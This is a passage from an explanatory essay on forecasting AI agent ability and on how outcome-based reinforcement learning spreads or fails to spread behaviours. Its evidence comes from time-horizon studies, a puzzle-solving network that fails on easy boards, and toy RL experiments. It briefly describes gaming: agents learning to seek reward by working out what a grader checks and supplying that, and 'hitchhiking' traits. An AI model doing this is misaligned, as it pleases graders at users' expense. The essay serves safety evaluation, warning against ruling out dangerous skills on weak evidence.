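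Forecasting is still well suited to learning from outcome reward, because hundreds of questions resolve every day and the forecast doesn't change the event. By contrast, a company that follows an agent's five-year strategy gets one outcome, and nobody learns what a different strategy would have earned.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known summary of what agents can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The metric puts very different models on one scale, and time horizons have grown faster than cautious forecasters predicted.

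In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that AI agents would reach a horizon of about 24 hours on software tasks by the end of the year. By early March, this already looked much too conservative, she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours, while the trend since 2019 would have put it at six or seven. The 95% interval for the 12-hour estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the tests contained few tasks that long.

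ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon estimate, at least for the kind of task in METR's suite.

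*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about agents in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tasks a machine can mark, and so leave out the messiness of real work.

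The ratios may be inaccurate for two reasons. First, Naam estimated the benchmark horizons by converting a general index of benchmark scores, not by testing those models on METR's tasks. Second, some real requests may be impossible, an objection he discusses. If a fifth of short requests were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon. But the gap is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it, and it is in the direction the forecast predicts.

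The shape of the decline with task length offers another clue. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, the success rate on tasks of length $t$ would be

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon would be 0.32 times $h$. Taking OpenAI's 46% on tasks of two to four hours as a success rate at three hours gives an $h$ of about 2.7 hours and an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes. Naam's ratios imply that OpenAI's actual figure was around 12 minutes. The two figures may cover different tasks and months, so this is only a rough check. Still, it suggests that length isn't the main thing that makes tasks hard for agents. Some short tasks seem to fail often while some long ones succeed, and a single horizon hides both.

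### What an average can hide

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, to predict the next move in a million solutions to randomly scrambled 15-puzzles. A simple program had written the solutions. The network solved 99.9% of 3,000 new random boards, nearly always with exactly the moves the program would have made. But when given a board one move from solved, it made a few moves and then failed by trying to move a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on an already solved board, and it gave its first wrong moves a probability above 97%.

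Random boards are almost never easy. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training puzzles would probably contain none. Every training solution passes through a board one move from solved, but the network had never started from one. It had learned to continue long solutions, which on random boards looks the same as knowing the puzzle.

The test score was very unlikely to reveal this, because 3,000 random boards have only about a one in a thousand chance of including even one that easy. An average covers only the cases sampled, so a weakness outside the sample doesn't lower it. Bhatia's network handles almost every position but fails near the goal, the reverse of a game-playing champion that errs away from its usual openings.

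Bhatia's network learned by imitation, so its failure isn't evidence about outcome reward. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, show how outcome reward can widen a gap of a similar kind. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million simulated games in which a player must, for instance, open a chest. The key normally works 80% of the time. Occasionally the lock has changed, the key never works and a hammer does. After $k$ failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

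$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}$$

where $\nu$ is how often locks change. If $\nu$ is 5%, this is 21% after one failure and 57% after two, and the best policy is to try the key twice and then take the hammer.

GRPO made the models better at switching from the key to the hammer when the switch appeared often enough in the simulated games. After two failures, the average probability of choosing the hammer rose from 56% to 77%, and after a single failure, when switching is premature, it fell from 22% to 10%. But when the switch appeared in at most one of 232 such decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. Training even cut the hammer's small probability by a quarter to a half, because the key usually works and so kept earning rewards.

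Coding agents face the same situation when a familiar function stops working after an update. If they rarely try the right response, training on outcomes may raise their average score while making them slower to abandon the old function. The experiment used models with at most 85 million parameters, and large models are trained on text about many broken functions, so how often this happens in practice is unknown.

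### What varied training favours

Developers now use reinforcement learning in about a million environments, according to *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026), which also reports that training one model, Beam, used over 100 million rollouts. If a run divided 100 million rollouts evenly among a million environments, each environment would get 100. A trick that works in only one environment, and that the model tries once in 10,000 attempts, would probably never appear in that environment's 100 rollouts, while a habit that helps everywhere could earn a reward in any of the 100 million.

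Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers predict that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. This arithmetic gives an intuition for why. Plausible examples of such strategies are reading error messages, testing work before submitting it, and seeking reward as such, which means working out what the grader checks and supplying that.

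The prediction therefore suggests that varied training alone won't make agents trustworthy. Variety should make special-purpose tricks rarer and general competence more common, but where graders reward something other than what users want, a habit of pleasing the grader also works across many tasks.

A trait doesn't even have to earn the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a toy policy with GRPO and gave some of its actions a trait that the reward function ignored. The trait spread when it happened to accompany high-quality actions and declined when it accompanied poor ones. The paper tracks this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, for a small update, the average level $\bar z$ of a trait changes by

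$$\Delta \bar z \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(z, r)$$

where $\eta$ is the strength of the update and the covariance measures how far the trait and the reward rise and fall together. If no attempt shows the trait, the covariance is zero and nothing changes.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a related equation to forecast how reinforcement learning changes the frequency of a behaviour. It measures how common the behaviour was before reinforcement learning and how far its rewards exceeded those of the alternatives. The equation predicts that the behaviour's log-odds grow in proportion to that advantage. The report fits one constant to a single run, then compares predicted and actual gains across 318 runs. The method also correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions. A behaviour's initial frequency was informative but often misleading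 by itself.

As with worked answers in STaR, starting out rare then slows a behaviour's spread only moderately. If the behaviour turns up at all and its advantage stays constant, one that starts in one attempt in a million takes about three times as long to reach half of all attempts as one that starts in one in a hundred.

### Ruling out dangers and trusting agents

A developer may misuse these limits to argue that a model can't acquire a dangerous skill, such as breaking into a well-defended network, because it never succeeded in testing and outcome reward can't reinforce what never happens. This argument is weak because the tests may have been too few to find a rare success, later training may include easier tasks that lead up to the skill, and tools may make the missing ability unnecessary.

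A moderate increase in compute can also be enough by itself to teach a skill that looked out of reach. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that the expected number of groups with at least one success by the new action predicted which of their runs would learn it. About 10 such groups gave a 10% chance of learning it, 35 gave 50% and 80 gave 90%. For a switch that no run had learned on the original budget, they increased the budget fourfold or eightfold, and 15 of 20 runs then learned it. Runs that learned the switch nearly always learned it for all nine rules at once, including some on which they had rarely tried it. The thresholds vary with the model and the training recipe, so these figures can't be applied to a frontier model.

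A limit is a good reason to rule out a skill only if it applies to every available method. Breaking a secure cipher meets that standard, though an attacker may still steal the key. Proofs about gradient training from random weights fall far short of it, because an agent with pretraining, tools and a large budget can use other methods.

The opposite mistake is to trust an agent with rare and serious cases because it performs very well on average. An agent that passes all of 3,000 random tests probably has a failure rate below 0.1% on such tests, but that could still mean up to a thousand failures in a million tasks. This bound doesn't apply to situations the tests never sample, which may include emergencies, attacks and, as Bhatia's network shows, cases that look too easy to test.

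Rare failures matter more when an attacker is searching for them. Someone who finds one board that defeats a puzzle-solver can present it every time, and the solver's 99.9% success rate offers no protection. Before anyone relies on an agent to handle rare cases, a tester has to create them deliberately by starting the agent in the middle of a task, breaking a tool it depends on, or giving it work that is already finished to see whether it leaves the work alone.
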